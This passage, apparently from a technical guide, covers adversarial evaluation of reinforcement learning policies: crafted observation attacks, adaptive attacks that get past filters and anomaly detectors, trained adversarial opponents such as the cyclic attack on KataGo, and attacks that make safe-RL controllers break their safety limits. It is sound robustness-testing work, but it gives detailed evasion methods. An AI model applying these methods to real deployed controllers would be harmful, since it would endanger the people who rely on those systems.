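Real tasks have too many states to solve the equation exactly, so practical attacks approximate it. The approach that needs the least computation is to estimate the value of each action and push the victim towards low-value ones. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, the attacker runs PGD on the perturbed observation õ to lower Q(s, π(õ)). The value uses the true state s, and only the action depends on õ. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that an earlier version of the attack had used the false state in both places, and that correcting this made the attack more successful.

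The critic left over from the victim's training is often a poor source for Q. PPO's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so an attack that lowers its output finds an observation that looks like a bad situation but may still produce a sensible action. On the walking robot Walker2d, this attack reduced a PPO policy's return only from 4,620 to 4,589, so an evaluator who ran no other attack would have passed the policy.

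Robust SARSA learns a new Q for the fixed victim. The evaluator runs the victim without an attack and records each state, action, reward, next state and next action, then trains a network so that Q(s, a) matches r + γQ(s′, a′). A second term in the training loss penalises large changes in Q for small changes in the action, since a jagged Q would give PGD meaningless directions. On the same Walker2d policy, Robust SARSA cut the return to 914.

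This attack still uses a Q that describes a future without attacks, so it would make the same mistake at the junction. But it takes little compute and has often done serious damage, so an evaluator can reasonably run it before attacks that need more compute.

### SA-RL: training a network to write the observation

The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues trains the attacker directly. Later work calls the attack SA-RL. One round goes as follows.

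1. The attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the permitted set and passes the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state.
4. The program stores (s, Δ, −r, s′), and after a batch of such steps PPO updates the attacker's network.

To use the procedure, the evaluator only has to run the victim and doesn't need its weights or gradients. The evaluator can also replace −r with a reward for another goal from the threat statement, such as one point for every second the satellite turns faster than 20° per second.

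Earlier attacks had made the Ant and HalfCheetah robots more or less stop, but SA-RL made them run backwards, with returns of −872 and −660 respectively.

The difficulty is the size of the search, because the attacker has to output one number for each of the victim's inputs and find good ones by trial and error. This is practical for the satellite's 39 inputs but close to hopeless for 28,224 pixels. In tests by Sun and colleagues, SA-RL left a DQN policy's Pong score at 20 out of 21, while random noise left it at 21.

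### PA-AD: choosing the action first

Sun and colleagues split the job in two. In their attack, PA-AD, a trained network called the director chooses which action the victim should take. A gradient step then looks for a permitted observation that produces it. For discrete actions and a victim that always takes its top-scoring action, the second part maximises

π(â|õ) − max_{a≠â} π(a|õ)

where â is the director's choice. For continuous actions, it minimises the distance between π(õ) and â. The director learns from minus the victim's reward, as in SA-RL, but has much less to learn. For the satellite it would output 3 torques instead of 39 readings, and in an Atari game it picks one of at most 18 buttons.

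If the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the gradient step shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that some worst-case attack always lies at this limit, so the search can ignore smaller shifts without missing the worst case.

| | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
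|---|---|---|---|
| Trained part | Estimate of action values | Network that outputs the false observation | Network that chooses the action |
| Learned by trial and error, for the satellite | Nothing | 39 numbers per step | 3 numbers per step |
| Needs the victim's weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows for later attacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect solution is the worst case | Not always | Yes | Yes, if the gradient step is also perfect |
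| Training time on Ant, 2021 hardware | Not reported | 4.88 hours | 3.76 hours |

The guarantees for SA-RL and PA-AD apply to optimal solutions, which deep reinforcement learning rarely finds. In MountainCar, a toy task in which a car must climb a hill and the lowest possible return is −200, PA-AD lowered the return to −199.45. With the same amount of training, SA-RL lowered it only to −128, even though its guarantee is cleaner.

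The original results for PPO policies on simulated robots are five years old, but they show how much attack methods can differ in their effect on the same victim policies.

| Average return | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust SARSA | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
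| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The HalfCheetah results contradict the abstract's claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks. The comparison also favours PA-AD because PA-AD uses the victim's weights and SA-RL does not. An evaluator with the weights should run both, since neither is always stronger. This no longer requires combining several research codebases, because Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, released advrl, a software library that includes learned attacks.

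Atari policies did even worse. With a perturbation budget of 0.0005 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, PA-AD cut a DQN policy's RoadRunner score from 46,278 to zero, while SA-RL cut it only to 43,615.

### Attacking a defended policy

Vendors may respond to such results by adding a defence, either in training or as a filter in front of the policy. The evaluator then needs an adaptive attack, one designed against that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences, mostly for image classifiers, even though the defences' designers had already attempted adaptive tests. This shows that testing one's own defence properly is hard, but it doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the 13 were chosen as teaching examples.

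If a filter D processes the observation, the policy acts on D(õ), so the attacker must optimise through both D and the policy. Attacking the policy alone and then passing the result through the filter tests whether the filter stops an attacker who does not know about it.

Quantisation, or rounding, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a filter rounds the shuttle's radar reading to the nearest half metre. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and FGSM finds no attack. But if the true gap is 11.7 metres, which rounds to 11.5, a shift of 0.06 metres makes it round to 12.0, which is in the range where the shuttle wrongly accelerates. The usual remedy, from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), is to apply the real rounding when running the policy but treat it as leaving the reading unchanged when computing the gradient. If the policy has only one or two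 inputs, the evaluator can try every rounded value within reach.

Smoothing replaces each reading with an average, say of the last five. An attack that shifts one reading by half a metre then shifts the average by only 0.1 metres. An adaptive attacker can move the average by the full half metre by shifting all five readings by that amount in the same direction, if the timing line allows five false readings. Where the filter adds random noise, a gradient from a single draw is mostly noise, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws.

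If a detector raises an alarm when an observation looks wrong, the attacker searches only among observations that pass, or subtracts a penalty for each alarm from the quantity being maximised. Suppose the shuttle's detector flags any reading more than 0.2 metres from what the previous one predicts. It catches a sudden half-metre error but misses one that grows to half a metre over five seconds, at 0.1 metres a second. The threat statement should also specify what happens after an alarm. If the shuttle makes an emergency stop, an attacker who only wants it out of service may set off the alarm on purpose.

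Adapting SA-RL to any of these filters takes almost no extra work. The evaluator puts the filter inside the environment, between the attacker's output and the victim, and trains as before. If the filter has memory, the evaluator also adds that memory to the attacker's state. PA-AD needs a usable gradient through the filter, or an approximation of one.

Defences built into training have also fared badly against better attacks. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues designed SA-PPO, a version of PPO that keeps actions stable under small input changes. On Ant, an SA-PPO policy kept a return of 2,511 under SA-RL, then the strongest known attack, but PA-AD reduced its return to −1,296 with the same budget. A policy with memory, trained against SA-RL with the same stability penalty, fell from 3,765 under SA-RL to 220 under PA-AD. Attacks also need retuning for each victim, because Andam and colleagues found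 that the settings that work best on one victim are often ineffective on another.

### Signs of a broken attack

When an attack fails, the result looks the same whether the attack has a bug or the policy is robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists checks for distinguishing these two cases in image classifiers. Most of the checks also work for policies, with some adjustment.

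PGD should never do worse than FGSM, since it can reach every observation that FGSM can. If it does, the step size is probably wrong or the projection has an error. For policies, the evaluator should compare the values of J that the two attacks reach at individual observations before comparing returns. As the junction example showed, an attack can reach a higher J yet do less harm over the episode. In that case the fault is in the choice of J, not in the code.

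Random noise should not do more damage than an optimised attack either. In the 2021 results from Zhang and colleagues, random noise cut an SA-PPO policy's return on Hopper to 2,710, while the attack using the critic left over from training gave a return of 3,789, slightly above the return with no attack. An attack transferred from a different policy should not do more damage than one computed on the victim. When it does, the victim's gradients are usually a poor guide for the attack.

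Raising the budget is another easy test. A larger budget includes every attack that a smaller one does, so the damage should not shrink, apart from chance variation between episodes. With no limit, the attacker could send the same blank reading at every step, and the evaluator can measure how the policy does on blank readings. An unlimited attack is broken if the policy does better under it than on blank readings.

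Identical scores under every attack are harder to interpret. The false observations may never reach the policy, perhaps because the program reads a saved copy of the true ones, or every gradient may be zero. The scores may also be correct. Sun and colleagues ran five optimised attacks on SA-DQN, a defended DQN policy, in the game BankHeist. Its average scores were between 1,233 and 1,237 under attack, and 1,237 with no attack. A certificate covering more than 98% of the policy's actions at that budget gave independent evidence that these scores were correct. Another defended policy, RADIAL-A3C, scored 847 or 848 under every attack at a budget of 1/255. At 3/255, PA-AD cut its score to 620, so at least that attack was reaching the policy.

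Trying several attacks guards against some of these errors, but the attacks that work best on undefended policies may not work best on defended ones. Sun and colleagues found that adding momentum to the attack that makes the best action less likely worked at least as well as the plain version on every undefended Atari policy they tested. Against RADIAL-DQN, which is trained to resist attacks, the plain version was much stronger in RoadRunner at a budget of 3/255, cutting the agent's score to 9,808, compared with 35,598 under the momentum version.

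Finally, the evaluator can test the attack code on a problem with a known answer, such as the junction, which takes a few lines to program. An attack that plans ahead should reduce the return to −30. If the attack only reduces it to 24, it has found the biggest change of action but missed the trap.

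## Training opponents to defeat the policy

An attacker who cannot tamper with the shuttle's radar may still be able to drive the truck ahead of it. The shuttle's policy accelerates when the radar reads a gap of about 12 metres, so a truck driver who knows this can make the shuttle hit the truck from behind by slowing slightly until the true gap is 12 metres, even though every radar reading is accurate.

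Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They argued that attackers usually cannot edit what a policy observes. A pedestrian can change a car's camera image only by moving, and a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot alter anyone else's. Their attacker is therefore an *adversarial opponent*, another agent in the same environment that is trained to take legal actions that make the victim policy fail.

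### The frozen-victim procedure

The procedure works like SA-RL, except that the attacker outputs a real move instead of a false observation. Freezing the victim is realistic as well as convenient, because operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. If T gives the next state from the current state and both agents' actions, the attacker faces

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(·|s)

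where a_α is the attacker's action and a_v is the victim's. Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker a positive reward at the end of a game it won and a negative one after a loss or a draw, and trained it with PPO.

An adversary's high win rate does not by itself establish a flaw in the victim, because a better player would win too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore look for a third player that loses to the victim but beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. They also record the adversary's training compute, since training a copy of the victim for long enough may produce a stronger player.

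The evaluator should also run untrained opponents, such as one that moves at random and one that does nothing. If the victim loses to these, it is fragile against unfamiliar behavior in general, and beating it does not require a trained adversary.

### Humanoid robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against policies for simulated two-player robot contests. Another team had trained these victim policies by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each adversary training run took 20 million steps, or 1.5% to 2.9% as many, and about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues did five runs per victim and kept the best adversary, so the whole attack took 7% to 15% as many steps as training the victim, plus a search for good PPO settings.

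In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while a blocker trained to defeat that particular runner won 86%. The trained blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so seeing something unfamiliar was not enough to make the runner fall.

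To find out how the adversary was winning, the team repeated the games with a "masked" victim. They fixed the victim's input for the opponent's position at a typical starting position, so the victim could not see what the opponent was doing.

| Blocker's win rate | Victim sees the blocker | Victim is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

The runner predictably did worse when it could not see a normal blocker, but it became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversary. The adversary cannot have been winning by physical obstruction, since that would have worked just as well against a blind runner. It won through what the runner saw, which makes this an observation attack carried out through the adversary's body movements rather than by altering the runner's input directly.

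Results varied more in the other games. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, the adversary also won without standing up, but goalkeepers that moved randomly or stayed limp won 30% to 50% of games against some victims, so part of its success did not depend on training. In sumo between humanoids, a fall loses the match, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of matches against the other two victims, less than normal opponents did.

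The attack worked poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs. Its joint positions make up 15 of them in that game, compared with 24 in the humanoid version. But four-legged robots are also steadier than two-legged ones, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

The team then trained the runner further against its adversary, and the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the original had. It won differently, by lying flat and tripping the runner up, which suggests that the extra training had removed some of the original weakness. Training against the adversary alone also made the runner forget how to play a normal blocker, but mixing in normal games mostly prevented this.

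### The attack on superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search that looks ahead. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

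When the adversary looks ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, whereas a Go program normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The attacker must therefore be able to run a copy of KataGo but does not need to read its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

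Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. An amateur would see the danger and capture the small group first.

| KataGo's search | Cyclic adversary's win rate | Games |
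|---|---|---|
| None, patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits, original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits, original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits, original | 72% | 50 |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Its training took 2,223 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, but a later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the share to 10%.

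For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A safety monitor based on the policy's confidence would have triggered too late.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records. Playing without a computer's help on a public server, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the strategy against several other Go programs, including closed-source ones. The trained adversary did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those win rates understate the threat, because a person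 who understands the strategy can adapt it to a new program.

### Attempts to defend the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. In May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

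Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first, iterated adversarial training, alternated for nine rounds between improving the adversary and training KataGo against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness.

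| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | New attack's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
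| Same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. The differences between them look minor to a human, who would find them about equally easy to defend against, but networks that learned to stop one variation did not thereby learn to stop the next.

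The compute column includes all the compute inherited from earlier attacks, which explains the 467%. Once a working attack exists, renewing it after each patch takes little new compute. Excluding inherited compute, adapting the existing adversary to the transformer took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days of new training, or 0.7% of the 41,511 spent on the network.

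The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But nine rounds of adversarial training weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original network beat the defended one in 66% of games. In total, the attacking half of the rounds used 18 times as much compute as the defending half. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, but that it is difficult to find enough different attacks to train on.

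*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined both kinds of network and reports that this design cut a cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a real improvement against an existing attack, but KataGo had already done better against its original adversary before a retrained one beat it. The paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work, so the mixed design has not yet been tested against retrained adversaries like those that beat the earlier defences.

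### Neutral agents

Most vehicles around a driverless car are not competing with it, unlike an opponent in Go or sumo. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents to make a victim policy fail. They tested this in a simple driving simulator and in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where neutral units stood between two armies but could not attack the victim's army.

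A bystander cannot just use minus the victim's reward, because it may not know what that reward is. Peng and colleagues instead list the ways the victim can fail, such as taking damage or running out of time, and add up a score R_j for each with a hand-chosen weight W_j:

R = Σ_j W_j R_j

Computing these scores at every step would require seeing the whole environment. A bystander sees only part of it, so the team trained a network with memory, M, to estimate the reward from the bystander's observations o_t. It learns only from the outcome R_total at the end of the episode, by minimising

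(R_total − Σ_t M(o_t))²

On four StarCraft maps, the victims' win rates fell from at least 95% to at most 10%. On a simulated highway, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection it fell from 72% to 28%.

The driving results call for some caution. Three of the eight vehicles on the highway and three of the six at the intersection were hostile, and the intersection policy failed in more than a quarter of runs even without an attack. The reported success rates also do not separate the victim's mistakes from situations that no driver could have escaped. A masking test, or a run with a competent human driver, would help distinguish the two.

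Restricting the opponent's behavior matters more in traffic than in Go. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because, in a cooperative setting such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A driver willing to wreck their own car can cause a crash with almost anyone. An evaluator who trains hostile drivers without restrictions will probably find such crashes and learn little about the policy.

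One remedy is to require the adversary to act in its own interest. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) poses the problem as

minimise U_victim(π_adv, π_victim) over π_M, subject to π_adv ∈ BR(π_M)

U_victim is the victim's expected return, and BR(π_M) is the set of policies that maximise the adversary's expected return when its partner plays π_M. The search can choose the partner, but the adversary must then maximise its own return with that partner. A driver whose reward includes getting home undamaged could still cut in sharply if doing so usually increased its reward, but could not ram the victim just to harm it. For the shuttle, a simpler version would require the truck to obey traffic law and would penalise the adversary for damage to its own vehicle.

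The threat statement should list neutral agents as well as competitors under "other agents", because most people on the road are neutral. It should also specify how many vehicles an attacker may control and whether they can coordinate, since Peng and colleagues found that adding attackers generally made the attack more effective.

### Are such opponents too unlikely to matter?

One objection to this kind of test is that a deployed policy is unlikely to meet such an opponent. Real opponents mostly try to win, and other drivers mostly try to reach their destinations, so neither would behave like a robot writhing on the floor. Few people could train for 20 million steps against a frozen copy of the policy they want to beat. The control experiments partly support this objection. Random movement beats the runner less than 1% of the time, so an opponent seems unlikely to find the right movements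 by accident.

Gleave and colleagues reply that the victims had trained by self-play to withstand opponents, and that the attack exposed failures this training had left hidden. A policy that has played only copies of itself has never faced a goalkeeper who lies down, because those copies never gained anything by doing so. An evaluator who tests it against more opponents of the same kind will miss the same failures. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play also caused the weakness in the Go case, because changing the type of network did not remove it.

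KataGo's history is the best evidence on the objection. The program came out in 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses before they did. A risk estimate based on those years of play would have been near zero. They found the strategy through a computer search that took millions of practice games, and people could then use it by hand without repeating the search.

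So the objection is weak wherever someone would benefit from the policy's failure and could get a copy of the policy or a similar one. It is stronger for a warehouse robot whose human colleagues want it to work. An adversary's 86% win rate does not estimate how often that robot will fail. The result is still useful because the evaluator can examine what the adversary did and consider whether an ordinary event, such as a worker kneeling to pick up a box, could have the same effect.

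### When to choose this test

Whether to test a policy with false observations or a trained opponent depends mainly on what the attacker can reach. For a satellite with no one else in its environment, false observations are the obvious test. For a trading policy that reads a secure market feed, the obvious test is an opponent that trades in the same market. A car needs both tests, since an attacker could interfere with its sensors or drive near it.

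Robustness to altered observations is weak evidence of robustness to opponents, and vice versa. An opponent is limited by physics and the rules of the game, and can change the true state by far more than any reasonable ε. Peng and colleagues tried CAMP, a training method that provides certificates against altered observations, on their simplest StarCraft map. The victim won 6% of games under attack, compared with 4% without the defence. This result does not invalidate the certificates, which cover a different threat. Conversely, an observation attack can produce combinations of readings that no opponent could cause, so a policy that fails under such an attack may still be safe if its sensors are secure.

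Training an opponent also requires a simulator in which other agents can react, and enough compute to play many games in it. An evaluator without enough compute can search for difficult starting situations instead. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for varied game settings that expose a policy's weaknesses and requires no training. MADRID is faster than training an opponent and works with any type of policy, but an opponent that acts throughout the game can create situations that are hard to set up in advance.

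The victim should run exactly as it will in deployment, including any search or safety layer, because these can greatly affect the result. If the evaluator finds a weakness and the vendor patches it, the old adversary is useful only for checking that the patch works. The evaluator then has to train new adversaries against the patched policy, some starting from the old adversary and others from an early or random network. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early network that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy.

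## Finding which inputs and moments matter most

A successful attack shows that a policy can fail, but the system's operator also needs to know what to protect. If nearly all the damage comes through three readings out of a hundred, the operator can add backup sensors for those three, and the evaluator can concentrate further attacks on them. Bissey and colleagues developed a procedure that ranks inputs and moments by how much damage an attacker can do by targeting them.

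### The game

They tested the procedure on CyberStrike, a network game they built themselves. The policy plays the blue side and controls four hackers. The red side has eight nodes, and blue wins by hacking one of them, the target. Some red nodes defend others. If a hacker attacks a node that still has a defender, the defender strikes back and blue loses that hacker for the rest of the episode. Blue therefore has to start with undefended nodes and work towards the target. At the start, blue does not know which nodes defend which, but one of its hackers can safely eavesdrop on a node to learn its defenders.

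The policy takes 100 numbers as input. Of these, 36 describe the hackers and nodes themselves, and the other 64 form an 8×8 table of which red nodes defend which.

### From one false reading to the final outcome

The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the policy, let it play, and record 10,000 decisions. Bissey and colleagues forced a random action on 5% of steps, since a frozen policy no longer explores.
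2. Take one recorded observation and use FGSM to change one component of it.
3. Show the policy the changed observation, and discard the attack if the action stays the same.
4. If the action changes, play the episode to its end with no further attacks.
5. Compare the final outcome with the outcome of the unattacked episode.

Covering every component of every recorded observation takes 10,000 × 100 attacks, or 1 million.

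The outcome can be any property that the evaluator can compute at the end of an episode, such as the number of red nodes left. The simplest measure of impact is the attacked value minus the unattacked value. If chance affects the game, the evaluator plays each version several times and averages over all pairs:

impact = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j D(p′_i, p_j)

p′_1 to p′_m are the outcomes with the attack, p_1 to p_n are the outcomes without it, and D compares two outcomes. If D is the difference, the impact is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the attack.

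For outcomes that are not numbers, D can be 1 when the two outcomes differ and 0 when they match. In games of chance, a policy that wins half its games will produce different results in about half of all pairs of unattacked games, so an attack that does nothing would score about 0.5. The evaluator should correct for this by subtracting the score obtained by comparing unattacked games with each other.

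Playing out the episodes takes most of the computation. If N attacks change the action and an average of L steps remain, the simulator has to run about N × L steps per repetition. With 200,000 such attacks and an average of 15 steps remaining, that is 3 million steps per repetition.

Bissey and colleagues reduce the computation needed by *stratified sampling*, sorting the attacks into groups and drawing some from each. An evaluator might group them by component and time step and play out 50 from each group. A plain random sample of the same total size could leave some groups almost empty, because few episodes last long enough to reach the late steps. When averaging across groups, the evaluator has to weight each group by its original size.

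### What the ranking showed

For a DQN policy, eight of the ten most damaging components described the defence network. Bissey and colleagues conclude that an attacker's best chance is to corrupt the policy's information about the network. The eight-of-ten result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because 64 of the 100 components describe the network, so ten picked at random would include at least eight of those 64 about 23% of the time.

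The individual ranking is more useful. The most damaging component recorded whether node 3 defends node 2. If an attacker hides that connection, the policy may send a hacker straight at node 2 and lose it.

The effect of attacking this component depended on the time step. At steps 0 and 1, attacks helped the victim by reducing the number of red nodes left at the end. From step 2 onwards they hurt the victim, most of all at steps 10 and 15. The early attacks may have helped because every connection starts out as unknown, so the attacker could only change this reading to show that node 3 defends node 2, which was true in the network used for the experiments.

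An average over all time steps would partly cancel these effects, so it is better to rank pairs of component and time step. The ranking should also account for how often an attack works. Suppose false readings of one component change the victim's action 1% of the time, and the victim loses three nodes when they do. False readings of another component change the action 50% of the time, and the victim then loses half a node. The first component looks six times worse if the evaluator counts only attacks that change the action, but the second does about eight times as much damage per attempt. The evaluator should then retest the top pairs on new episodes, because the largest of several hundred noisy averages is usually an overestimate.

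Bissey and colleagues also used t-SNE to map observations, placing them close together if they produced similar activity in the policy's last hidden layer. Attacks were more likely to affect the outcome in sparse areas of the map. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy had trained less on such situations, which is plausible, but the map shows recorded play, not training data, and t-SNE does not reliably preserve density.

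### Changes that a sound policy should ignore

An expert playing CyberStrike would ignore a false report about a captured node's defences. The expert would also ignore a false report that a captured node defends another one, since a captured node can no longer strike back. Bissey and colleagues call such changes *benign perturbations*.

Inputs that no longer matter make a convenient test because the evaluator only needs to know that changing them should leave the action the same, not which action is best. There are also many of them. Eight nodes have 56 possible connections, and 36 of those no longer matter once blue has captured three nodes.

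Two actions may be equally good, so a changed action is not always a serious fault. The evaluator should therefore run these episodes to the end too. If the outcome gets worse, the policy is relying on information that has nothing to do with the task, and an attacker could exploit this, often with false readings that an expert would consider unimportant.

### What single attacks miss

The published ranking comes from one custom game, and Bissey and colleagues did not test combinations of changes, which can matter even when each change looks harmless alone. For example, two nodes defend the target in CyberStrike. If an attacker hides one of them, the policy can still see the other and stay away. The policy might attack too early only if both were hidden. In that case, a ranking of single components would place both near the bottom. Testing every pair would take 4,950 attacks per observation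 instead of 100, which is feasible for a small sample of observations.

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) find critical moments with a method that allows for several mistakes in one episode. They train a second network that, at each step, either leaves the victim's action alone or replaces it with a random one. This network learns to lower the victim's return while keeping the number of replacements within set limits. In humanoid sumo, the victim failed in 65% of matches with no interference, 68% with random actions at random moments, and 88% with the same number of random actions at moments the network selected. In a simulated motorway merge, the failure rates were 43%, 47% and 72%.

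Replacing the policy's action shows when a mistake would be harmful, which the gap between action probabilities measures only indirectly. It does not show whether an attacker could cause the mistake, because the experiment changes the action directly rather than through the policy's inputs. An evaluator could use the method to choose moments, then search for permitted false readings that would cause mistakes at those moments.

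### Why the outcome should be a safety property

A ranking also depends on the outcome the evaluator measures. Suppose a shuttle earns reward for distance covered, and the operator separately counts the seconds it spends too close to the truck ahead. A false radar reading that makes the gap look larger would make the shuttle drive faster and spend more time too close. The shuttle's return would rise, so a ranking by lost return would put the radar at the bottom.

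In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *safe reinforcement learning*, where training maximises reward while keeping a separate *cost*, which counts safety violations, below a limit. They call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one. So any attack that raises an optimal safe policy's expected return also makes it unsafe.

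They built two attacks on this basis. The first searches for the permitted observation õ that maximises Q_c(s, π(õ)), the expected future cost of the action the policy takes in response. The second maximises expected future reward instead. Both work like Robust SARSA but with a different objective. The results below are for the reward-maximising attack on policies trained with a version of PPO that penalises cost.

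| Task | Return, no attack | Return, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

In four of the six tasks, the return rose while the number of violations increased sharply. Anyone monitoring only the return would have thought the policy was improving. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle the return fell, so monitoring it can sometimes reveal these attacks.

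Attacks designed to lower the return can miss such failures. Liu and colleagues found that MAD lowered the return effectively but often failed to raise the cost, possibly because a robot that performs badly also stays away from dangerous areas. In Car-Circle, MAD raised the cost less than random noise did. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares attacks on groups of agents, also notes that MAD does not account for reward or cost.

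An attacker may not need access to the policy to cause these violations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task to train three models: a substitute policy, a model that predicts the next observation, and a model that scores how far an observation departs from the safe recordings. The attack runs PGD through all three to find a false reading that should lead to a high-scoring next observation, then sends that reading to the real policy.

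On a simulated road, the attack raised the average number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. It did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. Recordings of another safe policy for the same task usually worked about as well as recordings of the victim. The attack also made a small physical robot leave an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack. The attacker altered the robot's processed camera data, so this test assumes access to its software.

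Total cost can also mislead, because it can fall when episodes end early even if violations become more frequent. In a task with a simulated drone, Fan and colleagues found that raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the violation rate from 0.092 to 0.264 per step and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. The early endings lowered the total cost at the larger budgets. For example, an episode of 100 steps at the higher rate produces about 26 violations, while one of 300 steps at the lower rate produces about 28. They therefore recommend reporting the return, the cost and early endings together, and they add the violation rate per step when episode lengths change.

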